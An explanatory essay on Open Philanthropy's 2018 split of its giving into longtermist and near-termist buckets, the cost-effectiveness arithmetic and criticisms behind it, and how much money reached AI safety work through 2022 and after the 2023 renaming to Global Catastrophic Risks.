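# Open Philanthropy's budget split between longtermist and near-termist giving, and what it meant for AI funding

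## Why did Open Philanthropy divide its money into buckets in 2018?

Open Philanthropy, which has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, is a grantmaking organisation that advises wealthy donors. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started in 2011. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends well-evidenced charities for the world's poorest people. In January 2018, under executive director Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, Open Philanthropy announced that it would stop ranking all its grants on one scale.

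Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification*, a short version of one of Karnofsky's essays, describes the foundation and Open Philanthropy as partners, but Open Philanthropy investigates and recommends grants, while Good Ventures decides whether to make them. Alexander Berger, Karnofsky's successor, wrote in Open Philanthropy's review of 2023 that the organisation is not a foundation and does "not ultimately control" what Tuna and Moskovitz do with their money. In the very early days, getting a grant approved meant sending Tuna an email. The sums grew quickly, and at Open Philanthropy's research event in June 2017, Karnofsky said that 2016 was the first year of giving at a high level, with over $100 million going out on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, not counting gifts to GiveWell's charities.

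Open Philanthropy began calling its near-termist giving Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) in 2021 and its longtermist giving Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) in 2023.

### How AI risk got onto the list

Open Philanthropy chooses causes before it chooses grants. It judges each cause by how much is at stake (importance), how little others are doing about it (neglectedness), and whether a funder could make progress (tractability).

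In March 2015 Open Philanthropy used these questions to rank global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could disrupt civilisation worldwide, and put biosecurity first. But it had just revised its opinion of AI. Two people had gone on its behalf to a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, and the open letter that followed convinced Open Philanthropy that a wide range of experts saw real risks and useful research to do. It was still unsure how neglected that research was, because Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to it and nobody could yet tell what gaps would remain.

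Later that year Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.2 million for the institute's research grants, then hired Daniel Dewey to work on AI full-time. In April 2016, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* (2016) made AI risk a major priority for the year because it stood out "unusually strongly" on all three criteria. Karnofsky and a senior colleague, Nick Beckstead, planned to spend much of their own time on it, even though this would slow their work on comparing causes. That September, AI was also the first issue in Karnofsky's essay *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016).

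AI was a priority for Open Philanthropy well over a year before it created the buckets. The buckets changed which other uses of the money an AI grant had to beat.

### From one metric to several

By the end of 2016, Open Philanthropy was working on criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, pandemics and AI, and it had no agreed way to compare them. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) was a first attempt to defend supporting such different causes. Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favours a certain kind of giving. These beliefs combine opinions about facts, morals and method that can be hard to separate. Open Philanthropy's policy was to put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

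The main argument for dividing the money was diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in causes like AI risk or animal welfare, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews and ten equal shares of money, and the first share does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving one share to each worldview does 14 units of good, while giving all ten to the best one does only 10, twice what its first share does.

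Karnofsky also appealed to fairness. He argued that people with irreconcilable values, bargaining before they knew which of them would be rich, might well agree that whoever got the fortune should also fund the others' favourite causes, up to the point where returns fall off. On the same guess about returns, the rich person would give up about half of what the money could have achieved by their own values, and everyone else would gain a great deal.

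Karnofsky conceded that the first argument has a limit, because diminishing returns cannot make up the difference if one worldview's opportunities are better by orders of magnitude. Longtermists think their opportunities are better by that much.

In a January 2018 post for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky turned a general attitude into a budgeting plan. He named three worldviews. A longtermist judges grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation. Karnofsky thought this position usually requires a view of population ethics on which bringing a happy person into existence counts for at least 1% as much as raising an existing person's well-being from low to high. He thought it also usually requires some comfort with estimating how philanthropy today might affect a vast future civilisation. A near-termist judges grants by the good that people could in principle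 observe within about 50 years, or counts future generations only up to a cap of roughly 10 to 100 times the number of people now alive.

Near-termists then divide over how much animals matter. On the human-centric view, animals count for nothing in practice, while on the animal-inclusive view, animals of most relevant species each count for at least 1% as much as a human. Longtermists could divide in the same way, but Karnofsky expected both views to have almost the same practical implications for them, so one longtermist worldview was enough.

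The buckets were divided by the standards used to judge giving, which did not quite match a division by cause. Karnofsky thought it distinctly possible that some work on catastrophic risks could also meet a near-termist, human-centric standard, since a catastrophe would kill people alive now as well as affecting future generations.

In the post, Open Philanthropy contrasted two ways to budget. Under the "default approach", it would measure every grant's impact in a common unit, such as lives improved per dollar, and fund the grants that scored best. Under the "diversifying approach", it would divide its capital into buckets and judge each bucket's grants by that bucket's criteria.

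### Four reasons against a single metric

It helps to see what the default approach does with longtermism. Karnofsky put the chance at "easily over 10%" that he would eventually come to believe that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today implies. Treat that as a 10% probability that the trillion is right, and give the other 90% to the simple count. The expected multiplier is

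0.1 × 1,000,000,000,000 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 100 billion.

With about 7.5 billion people alive, preventing extinction is then worth roughly 7.5 × 10²⁰ lives. In 2016 GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of one year of life for about $100, so a $1 million gift would save 10,000 years, or about 200 lives of 50 years each. An AI grant of the same size would save more lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 3 in 10 quintillion. No one can measure a change that small, but almost any guess would be larger. Extra doubt makes little difference to the comparison, because lowering the 10% to one in a million still leaves an expected multiplier of a million.

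Karnofsky gave four reasons for not running the whole budget on sums like this.

The post used chickens to illustrate **the lack of a common unit**. Suppose, as Karnofsky did, that you are split 50–50 between the two views of animals, that $1 improves 1,000 years of chicken life, and that $500 improves one year of human life by an equivalent amount. So $500 improves either 500,000 chicken-years or one human year. On the human-centric view, a human year is worth an "astronomical" number of chicken-years, and the table below uses a billion.

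| Unit held fixed at 1 | Value on the human-centric view | Value on the animal-inclusive view | Average | Better use of $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human year | A chicken-year is worth 0 | A chicken-year is worth 0.01 | 0.005 | Chickens, by 2,500 to 1 |
| A chicken-year | A human year is worth 1 billion | A human year is worth 100 | About 500 million | Humans, by 1,000 to 1 |

Both rows use the same beliefs and prices. Changing only the unit reverses the answer, because averaging a set of ratios gives a different result from averaging their inverses and then inverting that average. Karnofsky found the first row more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing between them.

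Karnofsky thought the same problem arises with the future. If value is measured in improvements to existing lives, a modest credence in longtermism gives the future almost all the weight. If it is measured in future lives made possible, a modest credence in near-termism gives the present almost all the weight, because a near-termist thinks those future lives are worth next to nothing and so values one existing life as much as an enormous number of them. The trillion-to-one calculation above implicitly used the first unit.

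The default approach begs the question against many near-termists. They have no settled view about the value of future people, but they distrust speculation about the far future, which has, or is widely believed to have, a poor track record, and they are wary of radical conclusions that rest on it. The default approach assigns this doubt a probability and puts it into a calculation whose largest term is itself a speculation about the far future. In the calculation above, the doubters' view had 90% of the probability and made no difference to the result.

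This seems the most persuasive of the four reasons, but it doesn't settle how large the doubters' bucket should be, and no neutral method exists for deciding that either. Karnofsky acknowledged that setting the shares would take many deep judgement calls, and he left the final one to the funders of Good Ventures.

Karnofsky expected that the default approach would end with Open Philanthropy going effectively "all-in" on something very like longtermism. Most of its impact would then be impossible to observe, or would appear only in very unlikely circumstances, so it would struggle to learn from its results or build a track record that anyone could check. It would also have less to offer donors with other views, and fewer staff to fall back on if it changed its mind. These are good reasons for even a convinced longtermist to do a fair amount of near-termist giving, but they don't determine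 how much.

**Outlier opportunities.** Karnofsky's principle was that, if two worldviews are both highly plausible, a funder should take a chance to do a huge and unusual amount of good by the standards of one when it means giving up only a modest, ordinary amount by the standards of the other. In the chicken example, each chicken counts for 0.5% as much as a human, and the funder has $100 million to spend. Cage-free campaigns do the equivalent of 5 human years of good per dollar, 2,500 times as much as GiveWell's charities. Suppose a treatment for a rare disease would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. That is 2 years per dollar, a thousand times better than the usual human-centred grant but less than half as good as spending another $1 million on hens. The default approach would leave the treatment unfunded and give the campaigns 1% more money instead.

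Karnofsky thought the intuitive case for funding the treatment was strong. He thought the principle applied even more strongly to longtermism, because so much potential value lies in the future that a longtermist would pass up even extraordinary chances to help people now. The principle could also justify giving some money to every worldview, since the first money into a field pays for staff and the very best grants. This won't persuade anyone who already trusts the common unit, because by that measure the treatment does less good per dollar.

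### What replaced the single benchmark

Before 2018, Open Philanthropy applied a rough common standard to its grants. It tried to judge whether a grant would do more good than giving the same money directly to very poor people, and used looser rules of thumb where it could not make that comparison.

In its 2018 post, Open Philanthropy stopped looking for a single benchmark and said it would compare each grant with the "last dollar" spent in the same bucket. Money not spent today stays in the bucket and eventually funds something else, and the last dollar is the least valuable spending it will fund. Open Philanthropy should make a grant now if it beats that last dollar by the bucket's own criteria, and otherwise save the money.

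The split considerably changed the standard for AI grants. An AI grant now had to beat the weakest longtermist grant that Open Philanthropy would otherwise make, either then or years later, instead of beating cash transfers on a common measure. The new standard could be easier or harder to meet, depending on how much money the longtermist bucket held and how many good longtermist projects there were to fund.

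In 2018 Karnofsky's candidate for the longtermist last dollar was research into general-purpose technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly in a pandemic. He thought this research could absorb over $10 billion, and guessed that it would cost $245 trillion for each extinction prevented. That is about $33,000 per life saved, counting only people alive at the time, which helps explain why he thought work on catastrophic risks might be worth funding even on near-termist terms. The estimate was very rough, and he expected most longtermist grants to do better.

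Another change was that senior staff working across causes would recommend how much each area should get, and specialists would then choose grants within their own areas. Karnofsky wanted fairly stable budgets from year to year, partly so that the specialists could plan. Weighing each grant against every other cause was also impractical, because the people who understood the grant were not the ones who understood the alternatives.

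### Objections

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that dividing the money into buckets is unprincipled, and critics have since raised it. He called the simplest version, an equal split between two worldviews, a "blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty", but wrote that it relieved many of the problems at once.

One criticism is that a funder who diversifies gives up expected value. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers two possible justifications for diversifying anyway. The funder might be trying to make the worst case as good as possible, or might be averse to risk. Neither fits what Karnofsky had written in 2016, which was that Open Philanthropy aimed to be neutral about the risk of achieving nothing. Berger's defence, quoted in the same post, is less formal. He argues that the internal logic of many causes is compelling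 and "a little bit totalizing", and that a funder may reasonably decline to follow any one of them all the way. This describes the motive well but does little to explain what the funder is maximising.

Sempere (2023) raises a sharper objection in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. If a funder gives each cause a fixed sum every year, its choices will imply different exchange rates between causes from one year to the next, and both causes can lose as a result. In an invented example, an extra $1 million in the first year would do 10 units of near-termist good, while the last $1 million in the longtermist budget does only 2 units of longtermist good. In the second year, near-termist opportunities are worse, so the last $1 million in that budget does only 4 units of good, while an extra $1 million would do 6 units of longtermist good. If the funder moves $1 million from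 the longtermist budget to the near-termist budget in the first year and moves it back in the second, the near-termists gain 6 units overall and the longtermists gain 4, and the funder doesn't have to decide how much a unit of one is worth in units of the other.

Sempere took the end of the single benchmark as a sign that Open Philanthropy had this problem, and recommended spending more on estimating the relative value of work in different areas, but admitted that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative longtermist work.

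The flaw also matters less for the 2018 plan than for the simple version, because Karnofsky's buckets held shares of capital and each could save money for later. In the example, the near-termist bucket could spend an extra $1 million in the first year and $1 million less in the second, while the longtermist bucket did the reverse. Both would get the same gains as they would by trading. Karnofsky also wanted to allow bargains between worldviews, such as one that gives longtermists more if the risk of civilisational collapse turns out to be high. The objection does apply to the wish for stable annual budgets, which limits how far a bucket can shift its spending between years.

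The longest public dispute was about animals. In *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, Simnegar (November 2023) used estimates of how much animals can suffer to conclude that cage-free campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The estimates came from Rethink Priorities, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded to study the question. Yet animal welfare had received an average of 17% of near-termist money a year. Simnegar also argued that controversy alone could hardly justify holding animal welfare to a minority, since in several years Open Philanthropy had given most of its longtermist money to AI risk, a cause many thoughtful people doubt.

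Emily Oehlsen, who led Global Health and Wellbeing grantmaking, replied in the comments that Open Philanthropy had not focused on comparing the two kinds of work directly. Each had its own rough funding bar, and staff tried to equalise returns within each area but not between them. Her team also estimated a much smaller gap, "within one order of magnitude, not three", which she considered inside the margin of error. Its estimate used lower moral weights for animals and a narrower range of possible welfare. The team also thought the best campaigns were already funded, so the next grant would do about a fifth as much good as the average in the study Simnegar relied on.

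The reply is a better response to the figure of 1,000 than to the argument itself. Even if spending on animals did only five times as much good per dollar, a funder with a single metric would move money towards it, despite the uncertainty, until the returns were equal. The money stayed where it was because Open Philanthropy set a separate funding bar for each bucket.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who said he was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, raised a version of the problem about units in the thread. Rethink Priorities had in effect fixed the value of a human and asked what fraction of that value each animal might have. Shulman argued that this choice largely determined the result. If a fruit fly's value is fixed instead, even a 1% chance that moral weight grows with the amount of computation in a brain makes an elephant worth immensely more than the fly. Shulman still favoured animal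 welfare over the other near-termist grants at the margin, because so few other funders support it.

Nearly six years after the 2018 post, Simnegar asked whether a gap of several orders of magnitude would change the allocation. Oehlsen said she would expect it to if Open Philanthropy became confident both in the gap and in the principle of equalising returns across the two areas, but at the time it wasn't confident in either.

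## How much was the longtermist side meant to get, and how much reached AI by 2022?

In January 2018, Karnofsky expected at least half of Open Philanthropy's available capital to go to longtermist giving. By the end of 2022, about 30% of the money it had given away had gone to longtermist areas. These figures do not directly contradict each other, because the first covers everything the funders would give over decades and the second covers only the early years. The second figure reflects the money available to AI projects by 2022.

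### Three ways to set a share

Karnofsky wanted something better than an equal split. In Open Philanthropy's 2018 post, he began with credence, roughly how likely someone thinks a worldview is to be right. He suggested using the probability that a person would endorse the worldview after long reflection. Someone who puts that probability at 60% for longtermism would give the longtermist bucket 60% of the capital.

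A split by credence doesn't account for how much good the money could do under each worldview if that worldview were right, which Karnofsky called the "total value at stake". In his example, a funder has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but B's opportunities if B is right are 1,000 times as good as A's if A is right. Splitting by credence gives A 80% of the money and B 20%. Under expected value, a dollar does 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units of good if spent on A and 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 units if spent on B. B's figure is 250 times as high, so B gets all the money, at least until its returns fall to 1/250 of their starting level.

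Karnofsky expected to compromise, giving B more than 20% but well short of the extreme. He offered no formula for the split. Averaging the two answers would give B 60%, but the argument gives no reason to prefer that to 30% or 90%. One reason he gave for compromising was that the multiple of 1,000 assumes A and B share a unit of value, and he was unsure how far they do.

The third consideration was what the worldviews would agree to if they were separate agents who could bargain. In Karnofsky's example, longtermists would get more money if the risk of civilisational collapse over the next 100 years seemed high, and near-termists would get more if it seemed low. He thought some thresholds between high and low would leave both sides expecting to gain. Nobody had made such a deal, so he proposed honouring "fairness agreements", the deals that the worldviews would have made before anyone knew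 which problems were large, neglected and solvable. Under one of them, longtermists would get more if catastrophic risks turned out to be larger than an uninformed person would have expected.

He listed several methods that might help to find such agreements:

- Minimax relative concession looks at how much each side gives up, as a fraction of what it could have hoped for, and makes the largest of those fractions as small as possible.
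- Variance normalisation rescales each worldview's scores so that they are equally spread out before adding them up, which stops a worldview from winning just because it deals in enormous numbers.
- A funder could also look at what other donors do. If 99% of the world's philanthropy already followed one of two equally appealing worldviews, that would be a reason to favour the other.

These methods can give quite different answers, and Karnofsky described his own thinking about them as "quite unsettled". Fairness agreements also require someone to set a baseline for how much risk an uninformed person would have expected, and there is no obvious way to check that estimate.

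Karnofsky expected interested staff to write down their preferred splits and argue about the differences. They might also enter their credences in a shared spreadsheet, as GiveWell's staff did for their cost-effectiveness estimates, so the funders could see the median and the main disagreements before deciding.

### Why AI made the longtermist share larger

Karnofsky thought it reasonably likely that longtermist buckets would together get more than half of all available capital. One reason was that longtermism had the most value at stake. This mattered more than his own credence in longtermism, because he was still sceptical of the population ethics that most favours it.

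AI mattered most to the argument from fairness. Open Philanthropy thought that transformative AI, its term for AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive within decades. Karnofsky argued that if so, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long-run future. There were also few other philanthropists working on catastrophic risks. Longtermists had therefore found better opportunities than they could have expected in advance, so they were entitled to more money under the imagined deal.

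This made the longtermist share depend on a forecast about AI, which Open Philanthropy set out to test. In 2019 it began what it called worldview investigations, studies of the debatable beliefs behind its choice of causes. The work was harder than expected, and Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the team had narrowed its efforts to one question, whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within the next couple of decades. It had three unfinished papers on the subject. Karnofsky still expected more than half of the capital to go to longtermist giving, but two years after announcing the buckets, Open Philanthropy had not settled their sizes, and he wrote that it needed a plan for doing so.

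### The other parts of the plan

Karnofsky wanted about 10% of capital to go to "straightforward charity", meaning giving that plainly helps people in need and does not rest on exotic claims. In the near future, this meant following GiveWell's recommendations. He found his reasons hard to put into words, but one was that he would have distrusted a funder who gave nothing of this kind if he had spent less time thinking about AI risk. Other members of Open Philanthropy's board worried more about self-deception, since so much of the other work was ambitious. The amount only had to be large enough to show a serious commitment, and Karnofsky thought less than 1% would clearly be too little and more than 50% too much.

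That 10% produced the $75 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for GiveWell's top charities for 2017. It divided the 10% into two halves:

- One half was 5% of whatever Open Philanthropy gave each year, because a commitment to straightforward charity means little if all the giving is in the past.
- The other half was 5% of all capital, which GiveWell could spend at whatever pace would do the most good. Open Philanthropy offered it a range of amounts for 2017. The largest, if repeated every year, would use up the money in five years, and the smallest would make it last 50 years or more. GiveWell chose an amount near the top of the range.

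Open Philanthropy added the two, subtracted what it had already set aside for GiveWell's running costs and for developing new charities, checked that the result had not changed too much from the previous year, and rounded it.

Karnofsky also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for scientific research and policy work, for about five years or more. His reasons were mostly practical. A funder with a substantial science programme can keep good scientists as advisers and recognise promising projects, whichever worldview they serve. This money could overlap with the other buckets, since pandemic research, for example, might count as both science and longtermist giving.

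### Where the money went

In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger put the split through 2022 at roughly 70% for Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) areas and 30% for longtermist ones.

The proportions were already about the same in 2017, the year before Open Philanthropy announced the buckets. The table groups the approximate amounts Karnofsky gave in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* by the side each area later fell on. Funding for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, is on the longtermist side, although some of it served other causes.

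| Area | Recommended in 2017 |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $40 million |
| Biosecurity | $15 million |
| Other catastrophic risks, mostly climate change | $9 million |
| Effective altruism | $7.5 million |
| **Longtermist total** | **$71.5 million (31%)** |
| GiveWell's top charities and new charities | $90 million |
| Scientific research | $30 million |
| Criminal justice reform | $20 million |
| Farm animal welfare | $20 million |
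| **Near-termist total** | **$160 million (69%)** |

AI received about 17% of the total that year. One $30 million grant made a large difference to the longtermist share, which would have been about a fifth without it.

In later years, GiveWell's charities account for much of the near-termist lead. By Berger's figures, Open Philanthropy allocated $300 million to them in 2021, when it recommended roughly $400 million in total, and $350 million in 2022, when it recommended over $650 million. The comparison is rough because some of each allocation was paid out after the year it was made. Still, these charities were getting more than half of annual giving, though Karnofsky had tentatively planned about 10% of capital for them.

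Even this was compatible with the 2018 plan. Open Philanthropy expected its giving to peak 10 or more years later, and its annual reviews suggest that it had recommended about $2 billion by the end of 2022. Suppose its funders had $10 billion to give in total, and 30% of the first $2 billion, or $600 million, went to longtermist work. Longtermist work would then need $4.4 billion of the remaining $8 billion, or 55%, to reach half of the total. A few more years of large grants could make up the difference.

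By the same arithmetic, almost any pattern of spending in the first five years would have been consistent with the plan, and Karnofsky had warned that all the expected shares could change dramatically. This makes it hard to judge whether Open Philanthropy kept to the plan. A better test is his expectation that over the next few years it would probably expand its work on catastrophic risks significantly while roughly maintaining its work on criminal justice, farm animals and science. The work on catastrophic risks did expand, but mostly after 2019.

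### What the AI programme received

Going by Open Philanthropy's grants database, spending by its AI programme began with a grant of about $1.2 million in 2015, reached about $40 million in 2017, and was just over $70 million in 2022. The 2022 total was about 11% of all the funding Open Philanthropy recommended that year, a smaller share than in 2017.

The years in between were very uneven. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fits a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by about $9.3 million a year in 2020 dollars but explains only 42% of the variation. If there were no trend, seven years of data would still produce a slope this steep, up or down, about one time in nine. The results also imply that a typical year's total was nearly $30 million above or below the average.

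A few very large grants explain most of this. In 2017, $30 million of the $40 million went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Most of the rest paid for technical safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and at two university groups. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. That averages $11 million a year, but the database records the full amount in 2019. Open Philanthropy's own reviews put it in a different year, because Karnofsky had already counted it in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*.

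The money was less concentrated by 2022. The three largest AI entries that year were $14.5 million for projects on aligning deep learning systems, $13.3 million for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on trends in AI, and $10.7 million for Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit.

These totals leave out capacity building. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recorded most of those grants under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", which also came to just over $70 million. They included $2 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety among other subjects, and several million for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The AI programme also funded some capacity building itself, through a scheme that trains new alignment researchers. Counting all the capacity building as AI funding would double AI's share of 2022 giving from 11% to about 22%. The true share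 is between the two, because the capacity-building money served both AI and other causes.

The AI programme's page gives an upper limit on AI funding through 2022. At some point after 2022, Open Philanthropy put the programme's running total at more than 240 grants and more than $370 million. The 2022 post had counted only 107 grants, so the total through 2022 must have been lower, and it was probably less than a fifth of the roughly $2 billion that Open Philanthropy had recommended by then. Tallies based on the downloadable version of the grants database can be badly wrong, because only three grants in it had the AI label.

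### Why the longtermist side did not spend more

Berger said that longtermist spending had been "limited mostly by the size and number of opportunities for productive grantmaking". In his review of 2017, Karnofsky had already called longtermist work "less shovel-ready" than near-termist work. He said that Open Philanthropy would consider how far to expand near-termist budgets and how much to keep in reserve for later longtermist work. A year later he reported that it had decided to err on the side of keeping more in reserve and would probably avoid major growth in its giving during 2019.

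If that is right, the size of the longtermist budget did not limit AI grants in these years. Open Philanthropy was already saving money for longtermist work, so promising that work a larger share of the capital would probably have changed little before 2022.

The shortage of opportunities was evidently also due in part to too little searching. Karnofsky described the biosecurity programme, for example, as largely "in transition" during 2018 while it waited for a new programme officer, who arrived in April 2019. In 2022 the longtermist teams used open calls for applications to find hundreds of grants to individuals and small projects, including the $14.5 million set of alignment projects.

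Berger (2024) admitted in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly on the longtermist side. Its grantmaking on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while its programme staff only doubled, so each person handled about three and a half times as much money on average.

Berger's sevenfold figure must either leave the $55 million CSET grant out of 2019 or spread it over several years. After the $350 million for GiveWell's charities, about $300 million of the 2022 total remained for everything else. Even if all of that had gone to catastrophic risks, a sevenfold rise would imply at most about $43 million in 2019, which is less than the CSET grant alone. Counting the grant in full would make the growth look much slower, but leaving it out probably gives a better idea of the workload, since one large grant takes far less staff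 time than dozens of small ones.

Berger linked the staff shortage mainly to the opportunities that appeared as concern about AI grew in 2022 and 2023, so his admission is weaker evidence about 2018 to 2021, when there were fewer organisations to fund. He also pointed out that other funders had neglected catastrophic risks for so long that there were few experienced people to hire.

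## Why did "longtermism" become "global catastrophic risks", and what remains of the buckets?

Open Philanthropy renamed the near-termist side of its giving in 2021 and the longtermist side in 2023, when "longtermism" became "global catastrophic risks". In the autumn of 2025 it renamed its AI programme and then itself. The 2023 change matters most for AI funding. "Longtermism" meant a view about how much the far future counts, and Open Philanthropy replaced the term because it thought AI and pandemics could kill a great many people soon.

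### Two portfolios and two chief executives

In 2021 Open Philanthropy promoted Berger to co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky. Berger was already leading most of the near-termist work while Karnofsky concentrated on the long-run future, and Open Philanthropy wanted to formalise that division. Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity and the effort to get more people working on the long-run future. Berger took global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform and the team that looked for new near-termist causes. Both reported directly to the board.

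The same announcement replaced "near-termist" with "Global Health and Wellbeing" (GHW). Karnofsky explained that the new name described the outcomes these grants were meant to improve, while the old one falsely suggested that the people doing this work didn't value future generations.

In 2018 he had separated the two sides mainly by how much weight they gave to the far future, but now he also put more stress on evidence. The GHW team relied more on precedent and track record, and it expected recognisable results within about 10 years. The longtermist team often worked where evidence was thin, and some of its key premises might not become clear for decades. GHW staff measured a grant in something like years of healthy life, and longtermist staff in something like the probability of a very long-lasting good future.

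Karnofsky and Berger led the organisation together until 2023, when Karnofsky stepped down to work on AI risk full-time and Berger became sole chief executive. Emily Oehlsen took over GHW and later moved to the catastrophic risks side. By March 2025 she was president and oversaw both biosecurity and AI, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). She and Berger, the organisation's two most senior people, had both risen through the near-termist side.

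### A bucket named after problems

Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" (GCR) in 2023. It explained in a footnote to its review of that year that AI risk and biorisk were not only long-term issues, because both "could threaten the lives of many people in the near future". It also renamed the team that recruits and trains people for this work from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

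This changes the argument more than a footnote suggests. A bucket defined by a moral view holds whatever that view recommends, and people who reject the view have no reason to add money to it. Anyone worried about AI or pandemics can support a bucket defined by those problems, whatever they think about people who don't exist yet. But a list of problems provides no standard for choosing between them, and it has no obvious place for longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes.

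The new name also weakens one of the reasons for having separate buckets. Karnofsky had argued in 2018 that near-termists and longtermists lack a common unit of value. But if the case for AI safety is that it protects people who are alive today, a funder can measure its benefits in years of healthy life, as with malaria nets. He acknowledged in the same post that some work on catastrophic risks might meet a near-termist standard. Open Philanthropy still kept a separate cost-effectiveness bar for each portfolio after the renaming.

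In Smith's interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), Berger recalls the organisation's reasoning for taking up AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". This fits either version of the argument, because the outcome is very big whether it means 8 billion deaths or the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards.

### Would AI grants pass a near-termist test?

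GHW's own bar offers a rough way to find out. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy said it aimed to give someone an extra year of healthy life for about every $50 it spent on GHW. The calculation below is only an illustration, and its assumptions are not Open Philanthropy's.

Suppose that the 8 billion people alive today have an average of 40 healthy years left. At $50 a year, preventing the loss of all those years is worth

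8 billion × 40 × $50 = $16 trillion.

Spending $1 billion on AI safety would then meet the GHW bar if it lowered the chance of extinction by $1 billion ÷ $16 trillion, which is about 0.006 percentage points, or 1 in 16,000. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the spending has to remove 1/160 of that risk, or 1/16 if the chance is 0.1%.

The answer depends on when the catastrophe would happen and how many people it would kill.

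| Catastrophe that $1 billion helps to prevent | Value of preventing it at the GHW bar | Cut in its probability needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction soon, costing 40 years per person | $16 trillion | 0.006 percentage points |
| Extinction in about 20 years, costing roughly 20 years per person | $8 trillion | 0.013 percentage points |
| A disaster soon that kills one person in ten | $1.6 trillion | 0.063 percentage points |

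The second row shows why the near-term case depends so much on forecasts. To a longtermist, preventing extinction in 20 years is worth almost as much as preventing it in two, because nearly all the value is in the centuries afterwards. To a near-termist who counts only people alive now, it is worth about half as much. The near-term argument is therefore strongest for someone who agrees with Oehlsen, who writes in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years.

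Even then, this test is far harder to pass than the longtermist one. A $1 million grant has to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 16 million, which a real grant could plausibly fail to do. With Karnofsky's trillion-fold multiplier, a reduction of about 3 in 10 quintillion was enough.

By Karnofsky's own figures, the longtermist last dollar might not meet the GHW bar. He roughly estimates that it saves a life for $33,000. At 40 years per life, that is a little over $800 per year of life, about 16 times the cost at the GHW bar. A near-termist might therefore fund the best work in the GCR portfolio but stop well before a longtermist would.

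The illustration leaves out the benefit of sparing survivors the poverty and disorder that would follow a disaster. It also leaves out the chance that a grant does harm, for example by helping to speed up AI development, and the chance that another donor would have paid for the same work.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make a related argument, that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much higher public spending on catastrophic risks without relying on longtermism. But governments face an easier test than GHW does. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, while at GHW's $50 a year, a life with 40 years left is worth only $2,000. Even counting only its roughly 330 million residents, the US government could justify spending $1 billion to lower the chance of extinction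 by about 1 in 3.3 million, a reduction some 200 times smaller than the one GHW would need. A programme could be an excellent buy for the government and still do less good than spending the same money on malaria nets. Shulman and Thornley's case supports lobbying governments to spend more, but it doesn't show that a global health donor should move money to AI.

The probability is the weakest part of any such calculation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters are left with personal judgement, because they have no set of similar past events from which to take a rate and no tested theory from which to derive one. A grantmaker also has to estimate how much one grant would change that probability, which is harder still.

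Open Philanthropy wrote that its staff and grantees "disagree profoundly amongst themselves" about how likely these risks are. As an example, it cited two papers on whether language models make biological attacks easier. One found that the models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, and the other, from the think tank RAND, reported that current models did not increase the risk. This question is much narrower than the chance of extinction, and researchers can test it with experiments.

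So the near-term case is serious, and the thresholds in the table are not unreasonably high. But two careful people could easily disagree about whether the effect of the same $1 billion would be above or below a threshold. Measuring both portfolios in years of life gives them a common unit, but it doesn't remove the difference in evidence that Karnofsky had stressed in 2021.

### From programmes to funds

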